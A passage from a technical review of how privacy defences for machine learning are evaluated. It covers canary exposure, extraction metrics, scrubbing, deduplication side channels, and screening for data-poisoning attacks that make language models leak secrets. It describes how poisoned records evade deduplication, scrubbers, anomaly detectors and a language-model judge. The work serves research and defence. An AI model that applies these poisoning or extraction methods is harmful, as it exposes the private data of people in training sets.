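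Unless researchers also run the attack on the poisoned model without the defence, they can credit the defence with stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. Jayaraman and colleagues recovered nothing through the reply service when each secret occurred only once, so any defence would have scored perfectly in that setting.

The clean models matter because a defence can affect ordinary leakage and poisoning differently. Tramèr and colleagues found this when they limited how much any one example could contribute to the loss of an image classifier. A moderate limit barely reduced membership inference on clean data but greatly weakened their poisoning attack. A much stricter limit brought membership inference on clean data close to chance, yet poisoning could still make it up to three times as successful. The stricter limit also lowered accuracy from 91 to 87 per cent. Testing only on clean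 data would have made the moderate limit look nearly useless and the strict one look more protective than it was.

### Exposure

If an attacker can obtain the model's loss on every possible value of a secret, the natural measure is how high the true value ranks. Exposure expresses this rank in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the secret)

A six-digit number has a million possible values, and log₂(1,000,000) is about 19.9. A secret in first place therefore has an exposure of 19.9 bits, and one in last place has an exposure of zero. To turn exposure back into a rank, divide the number of possible values by 2 to the power of the exposure. The averages that Tramèr and colleagues reported then work out as follows:

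| Exposure | Calculation | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 bits | 1,000,000 / 2^3.1 | 117,000 |
| 7.4 bits | 1,000,000 / 2^7.4 | 5,900 |
| 11.4 bits | 1,000,000 / 2^11.4 | 370 |

These ranks differ from the median numbers of guesses, 9,018 and 230 for the last two rows, because exposure averages logarithms.

An exposure slightly above zero is not evidence of leakage. In a fair ranking, a number absent from the training data is equally likely to have any rank, so half of these numbers score above one bit, and the average is about 1.4 bits. Experimenters can check this baseline by also scoring canaries that were never in the training data.

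The first two rows differ only in calibration, which subtracts shadow models' scores. Calibrating with two shadow models raised the average from 3.1 to 7.1 bits, and using more raised it to 7.4. The share of canaries that the attacker found within 100 guesses rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent. An experimenter who skips calibration could therefore overestimate the number of guesses an attacker needs by a factor of about 20, even with no defence in place.

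Exposure figures from different studies are often not comparable, because the highest possible score depends on the number of candidates. Jayaraman and colleagues ranked each secret among 200 sequences, which caps exposure at 7.6 bits. In one experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues used codes with about 8.8 trillion possible values but ranked each among only 20,000. A code that ranks first in that sample could still rank behind hundreds of millions of others among all possible codes.

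A high rank also does not mean the model will write the secret. In the reply-suggestion study, exposure did not predict which email names the attacker recovered. The attacker often extracted names with low exposure and, even with freer access to the model, missed many with high exposure. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that exposure measures how likely a secret is after one particular opening, whereas their attack makes the model write the secret in a different context. Name length may also have distorted the ranking, since shorter names scored higher.

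A test that looks only at what the model writes can miss leakage. Al Mamun and colleagues report that training with differential privacy stopped their poisoned models from writing a secret, but that an attacker who could query the loss still found it by comparing candidates. A defence against attackers with that access therefore has to be tested on both the model's output and its loss on candidate secrets, and pass both tests.

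### What counts as a recovery

When the attacker sees only text, the experimenter needs a rule for deciding whether an output contains the secret. A stricter rule results in lower reported leakage.

| Rule | What counts as a success | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Every character is right | Passwords, codes and account numbers |
| Near-verbatim match | The output differs by at most a set number or share of edits | Long passages |
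| Semantic match | The output has nearly the same meaning | Questions, ideas and personal facts |
| Chance of success in N samples | The secret appears at least once in N tries | Any of these, when the attacker can repeat a query |

Furukawa and Oprea, who studied the theft of whole questions, counted an output as near-verbatim if its edit-based similarity to a training question exceeded 0.75 on one dataset and 0.80 on the other. For semantic matches, they used a second model to turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and required a similarity of 0.85. They set these thresholds by inspecting examples, then used the same ones for clean and poisoned models. They also excluded the attacker's own questions, because these would have inflated the poisoned result.

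Whether a test counts near-verbatim copies as well as exact ones can matter a great deal for long text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia passages. They could extract 1.42 per cent of the passages word for word and 2.57 per cent when they allowed small differences. Allowing these differences raised the probability of extraction for some passages from zero to more than 0.85.

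For a nine-digit number, an output with one wrong digit is not a recovery, but an attacker who knows that only one digit is wrong has just 81 other numbers to try. A study of short secrets can therefore report near misses separately from exact matches. Semantic matching is not useful here because a random number has no meaning.

If a model writes a secret with probability p on each try, the chance that the secret appears at least once in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 0.65 for p = 0.1 and N = 10. This formula applies to one secret at a time, and using the average p across several secrets can give the wrong answer. If a model always reveals 10 of 100 secrets and never reveals the others, the average p is 0.1, but ten tries still recover only 10 per cent of the secrets.

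Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, measured how much a single query can miss. They gave Pythia models the first 50 tokens of 10,000 Enron emails and checked whether the models produced the next 50. When the 2.8-billion-parameter model always chose the most probable next token, it reproduced 1.3 per cent of the passages. With random sampling and unlimited queries, the figure rose to as much as 9.04 per cent. Always choosing the most probable token can miss a memorised passage if one of its tokens ranks second, because the output then diverges from the passage.

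The single-query test can overstate the danger from an attacker with very few queries. When a passage counted as leaked only if the attacker had at least an even chance of seeing it, random sampling took more than 17 queries to match the single-query test's 1.3 per cent. The decoding method can also change which of two models looks safer. Pythia with 1 billion parameters leaked more than GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion in the single-query test, but less at every number of random samples. A test should therefore use the decoding method and query limit of the product it is meant to protect.

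With enough queries, a model might also produce a passage by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues tried to extract emails from a collection the model had not trained on. At a minimum success probability of 10 per cent, the model produced practically none of them until the number of queries exceeded 50,000, and under 1 per cent even with very many more, compared with over 5 per cent of the training emails. Such luck is rare with long passages but much more likely in a test on common passwords.

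### What a result of zero can show

In many tests of defences, the attacker recovers none of 100 secrets. If each secret leaks independently with probability r, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − r)^100. This is about 0.05 when r is 3 per cent, so the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate is still about 3 per cent after a result of zero. With 1,000 independent secrets, the limit would fall to about 0.3 per cent. Cooper and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show that an experimenter needs about 300 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event that occurs 1 per cent of the time.

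The secrets in one model are not independent, however, because they share a training run. If a poisoning attack works in only one run out of five, perhaps because the poison must come before the secrets, an experimenter who trains one model has an 80 per cent chance of missing it, even with thousands of canaries. They would have to train 14 models to reduce that chance below 5 per cent. Panda and colleagues came closer to independence by using a new model and a new secret for each trial.

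A paper's margins of error may leave out the variation that comes from retraining the model. Jayaraman and colleagues give a spread for results with random sampling and none for decoding methods that always produce the same output, so their spread reflects only chance in generating the replies. An entry of "0.0 ± 0.0" in such a table means that repeated sampling never produced a secret, but the true leakage rate may still be above zero.

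Canaries can also change one another's results. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion parameters, to sort bank customers' questions, and inserted canaries with four-digit codes. When every canary appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.36 bits. In runs that mixed canaries with different numbers of copies, the median for those with four copies was 13.29 bits, the maximum possible. The mixed runs also changed the total number of canary examples, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

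They found a similar effect in a more tightly controlled experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads screenshots as well as text. They kept one set of canaries in the same positions and added others that appeared 8 or 16 times. The additions raised median exposure from 4.11 to 6.99 bits for canaries that appeared once, and from 9.97 to the maximum of 14.29 bits for those that appeared twice.

This matters especially for a test of poisoning, since the attack Panda and colleagues studied trains a model on invented records that resemble the real one. A large set of similar canaries could have much the same effect. The supposedly clean model would then leak more than it should, and the poison would seem to add less leakage. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by selecting canaries that have little effect on one another. Spreading fewer canaries over more models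 would also help, but would take more compute.

### Whether canaries resemble real secrets

Two canaries with the same number of copies can leak very differently. In the bank experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the model to end its answer with a customer's code. In some runs, the customer's message also contained the code, and in others the word "redacted" replaced it. They then tested whether the model could give the code when the message did not contain it.

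Median exposure reached its maximum by 16 appearances when the code had been missing from the messages in training, but stayed below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances when the code had been visible, which is about what an unseen code would score. The models trained with the code visible had learned to copy it from the message instead of memorising it. When the experimenters put a different code in the message, the model copied that one. A test that left the code in the message would therefore have shown perfect recovery from a model that had memorised almost nothing.

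A password that first appears in a reply resembles the redacted canary, while one quoted from an earlier message resembles the visible canary. The difference may be smaller when a company trains the model to predict messages as well as replies, because the model is then also trained to predict the password in the message. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing each model with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with it replaced by another value.

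Timing also matters, and its effect depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. The researchers inserted canaries eight times in the first, middle or last fifth of training:

| Learning rate | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 bits | 8.74 bits | 13.29 bits |
| Gradually reduced | 8.76 bits | 8.16 bits | 1.32 bits |

With a constant learning rate, the model had less time to forget canaries that appeared late in training, but when the rate fell over time, the last updates were too small for the model to memorize much. An experimenter who puts all the canaries at the end of training could therefore find either the greatest leakage or almost none, depending on the learning rate schedule.

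Tests on real personal data avoid artificial formats but make it harder to tell whether a model has memorised something or guessed it. A model asked to complete "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only addresses that appear in the training data. Given 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header, GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails.

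A model may write an address from its training data whatever text comes before it. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, tested for this on 500 documents that contained a real email address or phone number. He gave Pythia the text just before each one and drew 32 samples, then repeated the test with the wrong text. A document counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the address or number after the correct text but not after the wrong text. For email addresses on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this control reduced the leakage rate from 26.7 to 21.3 per cent. Across both types of data, the rate was 16.6 per cent (uncertainty range 13.6 to 20.1 per cent).

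The control does not rule out every guess. If the preceding text names Jane Smith and her employer, a model might infer her address without having memorised it. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) has the same problem with its benchmark of Enron addresses, because it derives each person's identifier from the address itself. It adds variants to separate recall of a particular address from knowledge of how names and addresses usually correspond. Random canaries are still the cleaner test of memorisation, though real addresses are better for checking whether canary results are plausible.

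Results for one type of data may not hold for another. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) studied email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, and warns against applying its leakage rates to government identifiers or to financial and health information.

### How an evaluation can flatter a defence

Average leakage can hide a defence's failure to protect some people. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with an absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. In a dataset of 50,000 people, it would raise the average leakage by only 0.002 percentage points, even though that person has no privacy.

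They found a less extreme version of the same problem in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. With false alarms limited to 0.1 per cent, membership inference identified 4 per cent of training images overall, but it succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time on the most vulnerable image. Measuring this image by image took 20,000 trained models, which is more computation than most researchers could manage for each defence. Aerni and colleagues got close to the same worst case with 64 models and 500 deliberately mislabelled images. On the 500 most vulnerable ordinary images, the success rate was only 63 per cent, because vulnerability fell quickly after the first few.

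Leakage was similarly uneven in Maricato's results for text. When the address or number followed code or markup, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia leaked it in 35.8 per cent of documents, compared with 12.1 per cent when it followed prose, so the overall figure of 16.6 per cent describes neither group well.

A defence can also look strong because the attacker in the test does not adapt to it. One of the five defences that Aerni and colleagues studied adds randomness to a classifier's confidence scores but leaves its ranking of the possible labels unchanged. Attacks that read the scores may fail, but an adaptive attacker would switch to an attack that uses only the predicted label, which can still succeed.

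In a poisoning test, the attacker should also be able to adapt the planted data. Tramèr and colleagues found that, under their moderate limit on each example's loss, one mislabelled copy of the target image still improved membership inference, but further copies made it worse, whereas more copies had helped without the limit. An experimenter who reused the best number of copies from the undefended model would therefore have overestimated the defence. The moderate limit did not affect another of their attacks, which mislabelled half the training data to expose everyone else's data.

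The canaries may also need to change to suit the defence. Aerni and colleagues point out that mislabelled images are useless for testing a defence that ignores labels. Similarly, if a filter removes text after the word "password", canaries that all use that word are a poor test of how well it protects passwords introduced as "login" or "PIN".

The last common weakness is an unfair comparison of accuracy. All five defences reached at least 88 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their original evaluations compared them with versions of DP-SGD, the usual way to train with differential privacy, that reached no more than 80 per cent. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to be similarly accurate, which removed any meaningful mathematical guarantee, and it still leaked less than all five. When they also used adaptive attacks and worst-case canaries, they found about ten times as much leakage as with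 the standard evaluation. They tested membership inference on images, so the size of the gap may differ for secrets in text.

The undefended model can also be a weak baseline. Jayaraman and colleagues trained GPT-2 for ten passes over the data, after which its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 48.3 on unseen conversations, compared with 43.4 after two passes. A defence compared with the ten-pass model would seem to reduce usefulness less than it does, and to prevent leakage that a shorter training run would already have reduced.

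## Removing secrets and duplicates before training

A model cannot memorise a password that it never trains on, so the most direct defence is to delete secrets from the data. Scrubbing does this for personal data, and deduplication removes repeated text, which models memorise more readily. Both methods depend on a program that detects what to remove, and a poisoning attacker may know how that program works.

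### What scrubbers catch and miss

Fixed rules look for a shape, such as some characters followed by an @ sign and a domain name. A trained recogniser is a model that uses context to label words as names, places, organisations and so on, having learned from text that people labelled by hand. Some scrubbers combine the two. Take this invented message:

> Hi Dana, the server at 192.0.2.17 still needs the old login, dreyes, password marigold. If that fails, write to tom@example.com or ask Priya in the Leeds office.

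| Item | Fixed rules | Trained recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| 192.0.2.17 and tom@example.com | Catch both from their shape | Catches them only if its categories include them |
| Dana, Priya and Leeds | Miss them, because names have no fixed shape | Usually catches them |
| dreyes | Miss it, because it has no @ sign | May miss it, because it is not a normal name |
| marigold | Miss it | Probably misses it, because it is an ordinary word |

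A rule that deleted the word after "password" would catch "marigold", but it would also damage ordinary sentences about password policies and miss "the wifi code is marigold". Jayaraman and colleagues argue that deleting such common words from the training data would make the model less useful. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares fixed rules, Microsoft's scrubbing tool Presidio and hybrid designs on CVs, and measures both how much personal data each removes and how many useful business terms it keeps.

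A scrubber must also replace what it removes. A blank mask hides the most. A label such as "name" keeps more of the meaning. A consistent pseudonym keeps even more, but it lets an attacker connect sentences about the same person. *LLM-PBE* (2024) also describes swapping in a random name, and first training the model on public text to predict scrubbed words so that it handles gaps in the private data better.

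The scrubber in the reply-suggestion study used fixed rules to remove full email addresses, IP addresses and social security numbers. Jayaraman and colleagues chose secrets that would survive it, for instance by excluding passwords that were all digits or shorter than six characters, so their results show only what can leak past this kind of scrubber. They also point out that an attacker can check beforehand whether planted messages survive off-the-shelf scrubbers.

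An experiment to measure how much leakage scrubbing prevents would need secrets that nobody had selected in advance and a comparison without scrubbing. A trained recogniser might also have caught some of the email names, since many contain a surname.

### Leakage after scrubbing

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-2 models fine-tuned with and without scrubbing, though without poisoning. The training data were court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare providers. The scrubber combined Presidio with Flair, a trained recogniser, and masked 21 kinds of personal data. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

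| Measure | No defence | Scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data the attacker extracted | 23% | 0% |
| Masked items the attacker reconstructed from the rest of the sentence | 18% | 0% |
| Masked items the attacker picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 1% |
| Membership inference score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Perplexity on unseen text (lower is better) | 9 | 16 |

The zeros look better than they are, because the researchers used the same recogniser to scrub the data and to find personal data in the model's output. If the recogniser misses an unusual name, the name stays in the training data, and the recogniser may well miss it again if the model prints it. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite tests in which recognisers found between 77 and 93 per cent of the personal data. On clinical notes, recognisers found 97 per cent of names but only 80 per cent of care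 unit numbers. Even at 97 per cent, about 300 of every 10,000 names would remain in the dataset.

Lukas and colleagues conclude from these error rates that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage. This inference is reasonable, but they did not measure leakage of the items that scrubbing missed. Panda and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Presidio failed to prevent the extraction of phone numbers, but the results in the table do not show this.

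The membership inference score fell much less than the others. Scrubbing can hide the name in a patient's record, but an attacker who has the rest of the record can often still tell that the model trained on it. Perplexity rose partly because scrubbing removed the names. When the researchers masked personal data for the undefended model too, its perplexity was 14.

Some models need personal data for their tasks. For *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) created medical and legal conversations in which a chatbot drafts a user's emails or finds nearby clinics, so its replies contain the user's details. Masking those details would remove part of what the chatbot is supposed to learn.

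Leaving personal data in the training set is also risky. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the medical conversations and gave an attacker only a person's name and access to token probabilities. The attacker's top 50 guesses included the correct email address in 15.85 per cent of attempts and the correct date of birth in 0.19 per cent. They also considered an attacker who holds the target's record with the personal data removed, which is the most informative starting point in their study. A company that publishes a scrubbed dataset but trains on the original would give attackers that record.

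### How removal affects the remaining data

Deleting one person's data from a training set can expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text after inserting email addresses into it, each exactly once. They prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of web text, deleted from the training data every address it output, and fine-tuned the base model again.

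The new model no longer revealed the deleted addresses, but it did reveal others. It took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the same prompts extracted no addresses, and other prompts might still have extracted some. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether chance variation between training runs explained this, the researchers retrained five models on unchanged data. In all five trials, the models trained after deletions revealed more unique addresses than these controls. The newly exposed addresses had low perplexity in the original model, so they were probably already close to leaking.

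Scrubbing many addresses at once can still greatly reduce total leakage, even if a few people become more exposed. In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on between 10 and 100 per cent of the addresses. With random sampling, the model trained on all of them revealed 283, while the one trained on half revealed 57. Adding other people's addresses also made existing ones leak up to about 7.5 times as much. Removing only the addresses that testers have extracted is less reliable.

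The order of training also mattered, because some addresses leaked only after the model trained on later text that resembled them. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they removed later text containing the names in those addresses and retrained the model, all but 10 stopped leaking. Panda and colleagues had warned that similar text arriving after a secret might make a model forget it, but these results show that such text can also make the model leak it. Borkar and colleagues used only ordinary data, so it is unclear how far an attacker could exploit this.

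### Why deduplication helps, and where poisoning gets around it

Exact deduplication looks for identical items. Near deduplication gives each pair of items a similarity score and treats them as duplicates if the score exceeds a threshold. Both methods then delete either every copy or all but one. A common method for text, described by Lee and colleagues in 2021, removes long passages that recur word for word in different documents.

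Deduplication reduces ordinary memorisation because repeated text is more likely to leak. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that leakage rose faster than the number of copies. Lukas and colleagues found that personal data leaked roughly in proportion to how often it occurred. The difference may arise because Kandpal's team studied arbitrary passages in models trained from scratch, while Lukas and colleagues studied personal data in fine-tuned models. If leakage is proportional, cutting ten copies to one would reduce it about tenfold.

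However, secrets often recur in different surrounding text. According to Panda and colleagues, the standard deduplication tool for text cannot handle repeated passages shorter than 50 tokens. It could remove a long email that every reply quotes, but not a password that appears in ten different conversations, as in the reply-suggestion study.

Deduplication can also miss planted passages when the text they share is too short to detect. Panda and colleagues, whose attack trains a model to memorise a certain kind of record, varied the personal details in their 100 planted passages so that no two were the same. The passages shared only an invented 12-digit number, which is too short for the deduplication tool to detect. The researchers based this on how the tool works and do not report running it. Their attack also extracted secrets that occurred only once or twice, so it did not need the heavy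 repetition that deduplication is meant to remove.

Scrubbing the planted numbers is difficult too. A rule that deletes 12-digit strings misses digits with spaces between them, and a rule that deletes all long numbers could damage the model's arithmetic. Deleting whatever follows a phrase such as "credit card number" would not be enough, because the planted passages introduced their numbers with different phrases from the real records. Panda and colleagues suggest adding dummy secrets to the data so that the model repeats those instead, but leave this for future work.

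### When one record decides whether others stay

An attacker can also use deduplication to learn about the people it is meant to protect. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studied leaks from the programs around a model, such as data filters and output filters. A deduplication program deletes one record because another is present, so an attacker who can tell what it deleted learns what else was in the data.

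Suppose an attacker has a photograph and wants to know whether it is in a training set. They contribute a copy with the wrong label. If the original is in the set, the deduplication program finds two identical images and deletes both. Otherwise, the copy stays and the model learns the wrong label. The attacker can query the model to see which happened. This is easier than ordinary membership inference because a model rarely fails to reproduce the labels it was trained on, so a failure to give the planted label is strong evidence that the program deleted the copy.

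If the program keeps one of the two images, the attacker's copy survives about half the time and the test becomes less reliable. With near deduplication, the attacker can avoid this problem by contributing several images that are each similar enough to the target to count as its duplicates, but not similar enough to each other. These images all stay if the target is absent, but if it is present, it links them into one group and the program deletes all but one member.

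Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with 250 target images and a widely used deduplication program at its default settings. The table shows how often the attacks correctly identified a training image with false alarms limited to 0.1 per cent, and compares them with the earlier *Truth Serum* attack, which uses several identical mislabelled copies.

| Deduplication | Earlier attack | Attack adapted to deduplication |
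|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | Not applicable |
| Delete every duplicate | 0.1% | 99.6%, with one planted image |
| Keep one, exact matches only | 3.1% | 45.6%, with one planted image |
| Keep one, near matches included | 0.1% | 96.0%, with eight planted images |

Testing only the earlier attack would have made deduplication look like an almost perfect defence. The program deleted that attack's identical planted copies whether or not the target was present, so they could not reveal its presence. Just planting one copy instead of several raised the attack's success from 0.1 to 89.8 per cent when the program deleted every duplicate.

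The attacker does not need to know exactly how the program works. One mislabelled copy is the best choice in three of the four settings the researchers considered. The attack with eight images depends on the similarity threshold, but it tolerated errors of about 2 per cent.

These experiments show whether a known image was in the data, but not what an unknown record contains. Debenedetti and colleagues also describe a text version that could fill in a missing word, such as the medical condition on a form whose wording the attacker knows. For each possible answer, the attacker plants text that overlaps with the form. The program cuts out the overlap only when the answer is right, leaving a recognisable remainder that the trained model predicts with low loss.

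They did not test this version of the attack. If the program removes repeated passages of 50 tokens, the attacker must know 49 tokens on each side of the answer and plant 50 texts for every possible value. Ten medical conditions would take 500 texts, while a four-digit code would take 500,000, even if the model treated the code as a single token. The attack is therefore more plausible for a short list of diagnoses than for passwords.

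### Why deduplication can break a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits the influence of a single record, and a smaller ε means a stronger limit. DP-SGD provides this guarantee for the dataset it trains on, not the dataset a company collects. If the company deduplicates the data first, adding one record to the collected data can remove many others before training. A guarantee that covers changing only one training record then gives much weaker protection to a person who contributed a record to the collected data.

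To measure the difference, Debenedetti and colleagues added 256 near-duplicates of one CIFAR-10 image. Deduplicating the data with and without that image produced training sets that differed in 256 examples. They then trained 128 models with DP-SGD and calculated the smallest ε consistent with the success of their membership inference attack.

| ε according to the DP-SGD calculation | ε for the whole process, at least |
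|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

DP-SGD worked correctly. The error was to assume that its guarantee covered the data as it was before deduplication. Earlier researchers had suggested combining deduplication with DP-SGD for extra protection, but against this attacker the combination protected people less than DP-SGD alone.

### Leaks from other filters

Output filters can leak data in a similar way. Some services block any output that matches a passage in the training data. If such a service prints a passage, the passage was not in that data. A failure to print it is harder to interpret, because the model may have assigned it a low probability. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that made the passage the most likely continuation, so a failure usually meant the filter had blocked it.

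The researchers then used the filter to recover secrets one token at a time. They built a filter from every 20-token sequence in the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models, and added 1,000 private keys of the kind people use to log in to servers. The attacker knew only the standard line that comes before such a key. The attack recovered about 90 per cent of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries.

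The researchers had added the keys only to the filter, not to the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them. Models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters gave nearly the same result. Training with differential privacy would not have helped, because the filter used the original data directly. The researchers also tested the filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and used it to work out that GitHub had last collected training data in about October 2021.

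Filters against poisoning can create the same problem. FoolsGold, a defence for federated learning, reduces the influence of participants whose updates resemble one another. Debenedetti and colleagues added a malicious participant with photographs of the person who appeared most often in the target's data. If the target was taking part, FoolsGold suppressed both participants, and the model stopped improving on the attacker's photographs. The attacker could therefore tell with 85 per cent accuracy whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5 per cent for a strong attack that did not exploit the defence. The approach worked less well against activation clustering, which groups training examples by the model's internal representation of them and removes suspicious groups. There, only 70 per cent of the images that the attacker identified as training data were correctly identified.

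Two further leaks involve what users send to a model. Many services cut off long inputs. The researchers recovered GPT-2's entire vocabulary, which includes some Reddit usernames, by testing how much text fitted within the limit. This took about 820 million queries. They also attacked a security filter that rejects images resembling any user's earlier queries. They identified all 1,000 images that other users had sent, with no false alarms, by submitting images and checking which were rejected.

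### Possible remedies and their costs

Debenedetti and colleagues discuss several ways to limit these leaks, but did not measure what any of them would cost in model quality.

| Option | Likely effect | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop deduplicating | Closes this leak | Models memorise far more repeated text |
| Review the data by hand | Might catch planted duplicates | Impractical for large datasets |
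| Train on a random subset | May defeat an attack that uses one planted copy | Discards data; several near-duplicates can still work |
| Vary the similarity threshold at random | Little, because the attack tolerates small errors | A much lower threshold would delete too much ordinary data |
| Include deduplication in the differential privacy calculation | Gives an accurate guarantee | The guarantee may be much weaker, because one record can affect many others |
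| Compare each user's queries only with their own earlier ones | Stops the query filter from revealing other users' queries | An attacker can spread queries over several accounts |

They also suggest that a query filter could reject an input only after a random number of similar ones, but they do not test this idea. They recommend that developers keep deduplicating training data despite the new risk, because models leak much more from data with many duplicates, and differential privacy protects much less when the same information appears in many records.

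## Screening contributed data and participants for poison

Scrubbing and deduplication act mainly on the secrets. A company can also look for the attacker's contributions and discard them before training. If it collects records from many people, it can screen each record, limit how much one person contributes, or keep track of who sent what. In federated learning, the server never sees the records, so it has to screen the participants' updates. All of these checks are harder when the poison is meant to make a model leak, because the planted text need not contain anything harmful or false.

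### What a screen looks for

Some screens look for unusual wording by measuring how badly a language model predicts a record, or by counting words that appear more often than in a trusted dataset. Others convert each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flag records whose embeddings are far from the rest. A company can also use a language model to judge whether a record is good training material.

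These checks can work well on poison that looks strange. Bouaziz and colleagues planted text in pretraining data so that a dataset's owner could later prove that a model had trained on it. They optimised the text for its effect on the model's parameters, not for readability, so it was close to gibberish. A standard quality classifier labelled every planted passage as low quality, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not report how much ordinary text it would also reject.

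The data-only attack by Al Mamun and colleagues also puts optimised tokens in front of its decoys. A similar filter might catch them, but the researchers did not test one.

Other privacy poisons look ordinary. Fendley and colleagues use the term "clean label" for poison that a human reviewer would consider correctly labelled, and "input stealthiness" for how well planted data escapes automatic or human review. The exchanges that Furukawa and Oprea planted, in which a user asks for a mathematics question and gets one, are clean label and have high input stealthiness, because the wording is normal, the subject matches the rest of the dataset, and the reply does what the user asked. The harm comes from what the model learns from many such exchanges, so a reviewer cannot see it in any one of them.

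### Four screens against one privacy attack

Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 of these poisoned records with 5,040 honest ones from OpenMathInstruct and tried to find them. They used three general detectors of unusual text:

- CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text and compares each record with them.
- DATE trains a model on artificial tasks, such as spotting replaced words, and uses its performance to score each record.
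- SIK converts embeddings into sparse features that make isolated texts easier to separate.

The researchers ran each detector on the requests alone, the replies alone, and both together. They set each detector to flag the most unusual 2 per cent of records, which matched the share that was poisoned. They also had a language model judge whether each record suited the task, answered the request, was safe, respected privacy and left safeguards intact.

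Precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned records that the screen flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The table omits the five combinations that caught no poison.

| Screen | Text examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Replies | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
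| CVDD | Requests and replies | 0.136 | 0.143 | 0.139 |
| DATE | Requests | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| SIK | Replies | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Language-model judge | Requests and replies | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |

Flagging 2 per cent of the records at random would give precision and recall of about 0.02, so SIK did no better than chance. The judge's rates imply that it rejected about 235 records, four of them poisoned, which is close to what chance would produce. CVDD probably did best on replies because the planted replies are questions, while most honest replies are solutions.

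If CVDD's rates held for the whole dataset, it would catch about 39 of the 100 poisoned records and discard about 66 honest ones, or 1.3 per cent of the honest records. That loss is modest, but the 61 remaining poisoned records could still do damage. When Furukawa and Oprea trained models with only 50 poisoned records, extraction on this dataset rose to between 1.2 and 3.7 times the clean rate, depending on the model. They did not retrain models on the screened data, so the leakage after screening is an estimate. It could be lower if CVDD catches the most effective poisoned records.

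The detectors were not designed for this attack, and the researchers removed duplicate texts before running them. Deduplication affects the results for requests because the attacker used the same request for all 20 questions on each of five topics, so the 100 planted requests shrank to five. DATE's recall of 0.400 is consistent with detecting two of those five. If a company then deleted every record containing a flagged request, it would remove about 40 poisoned records, roughly as many as with CVDD.

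Deduplication also hid what may have been the clearest warning sign: 20 identical requests, each with a different reply. A company could look for such repetition directly. It could also look for replies that appear elsewhere in the data as users' questions, because the attacker submitted each planted question a second time with an ordinary answer. An attacker who expected these checks could reword the requests and leave out the second copy of each question, though this might weaken the attack. The version that works through a chatbot already varies its requests.

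Better instructions might also help the judge. Its instructions were to keep only records that served the task of solving mathematical or coding problems, and to consider the activity, not just the presence of mathematical words. A request to write a question arguably fails that rule, yet the judge accepted about 96 per cent of the poison. Instructions that explicitly excluded such requests might catch much more, but would also reject honest users who want practice questions.

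Screening can fail even when the defender knows how the attack works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour a particular country, religion or politician using short replies that never mentioned it. None of the eleven defences they tried reliably stopped the attack. These included a judge given a full description of the attack, a second model that paraphrased every reply, and four detectors based on embeddings. Their judge and word counts did stop more conventional poisoning.

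That study concerned opinions, not leakage, and most of its training sets consisted entirely of poison, far more than an ordinary contributor could supply. Furukawa and Oprea's poison also has a visible feature, the request for a question, which gives a screen built for it more to detect.

### Why a small percentage of poison can be enough

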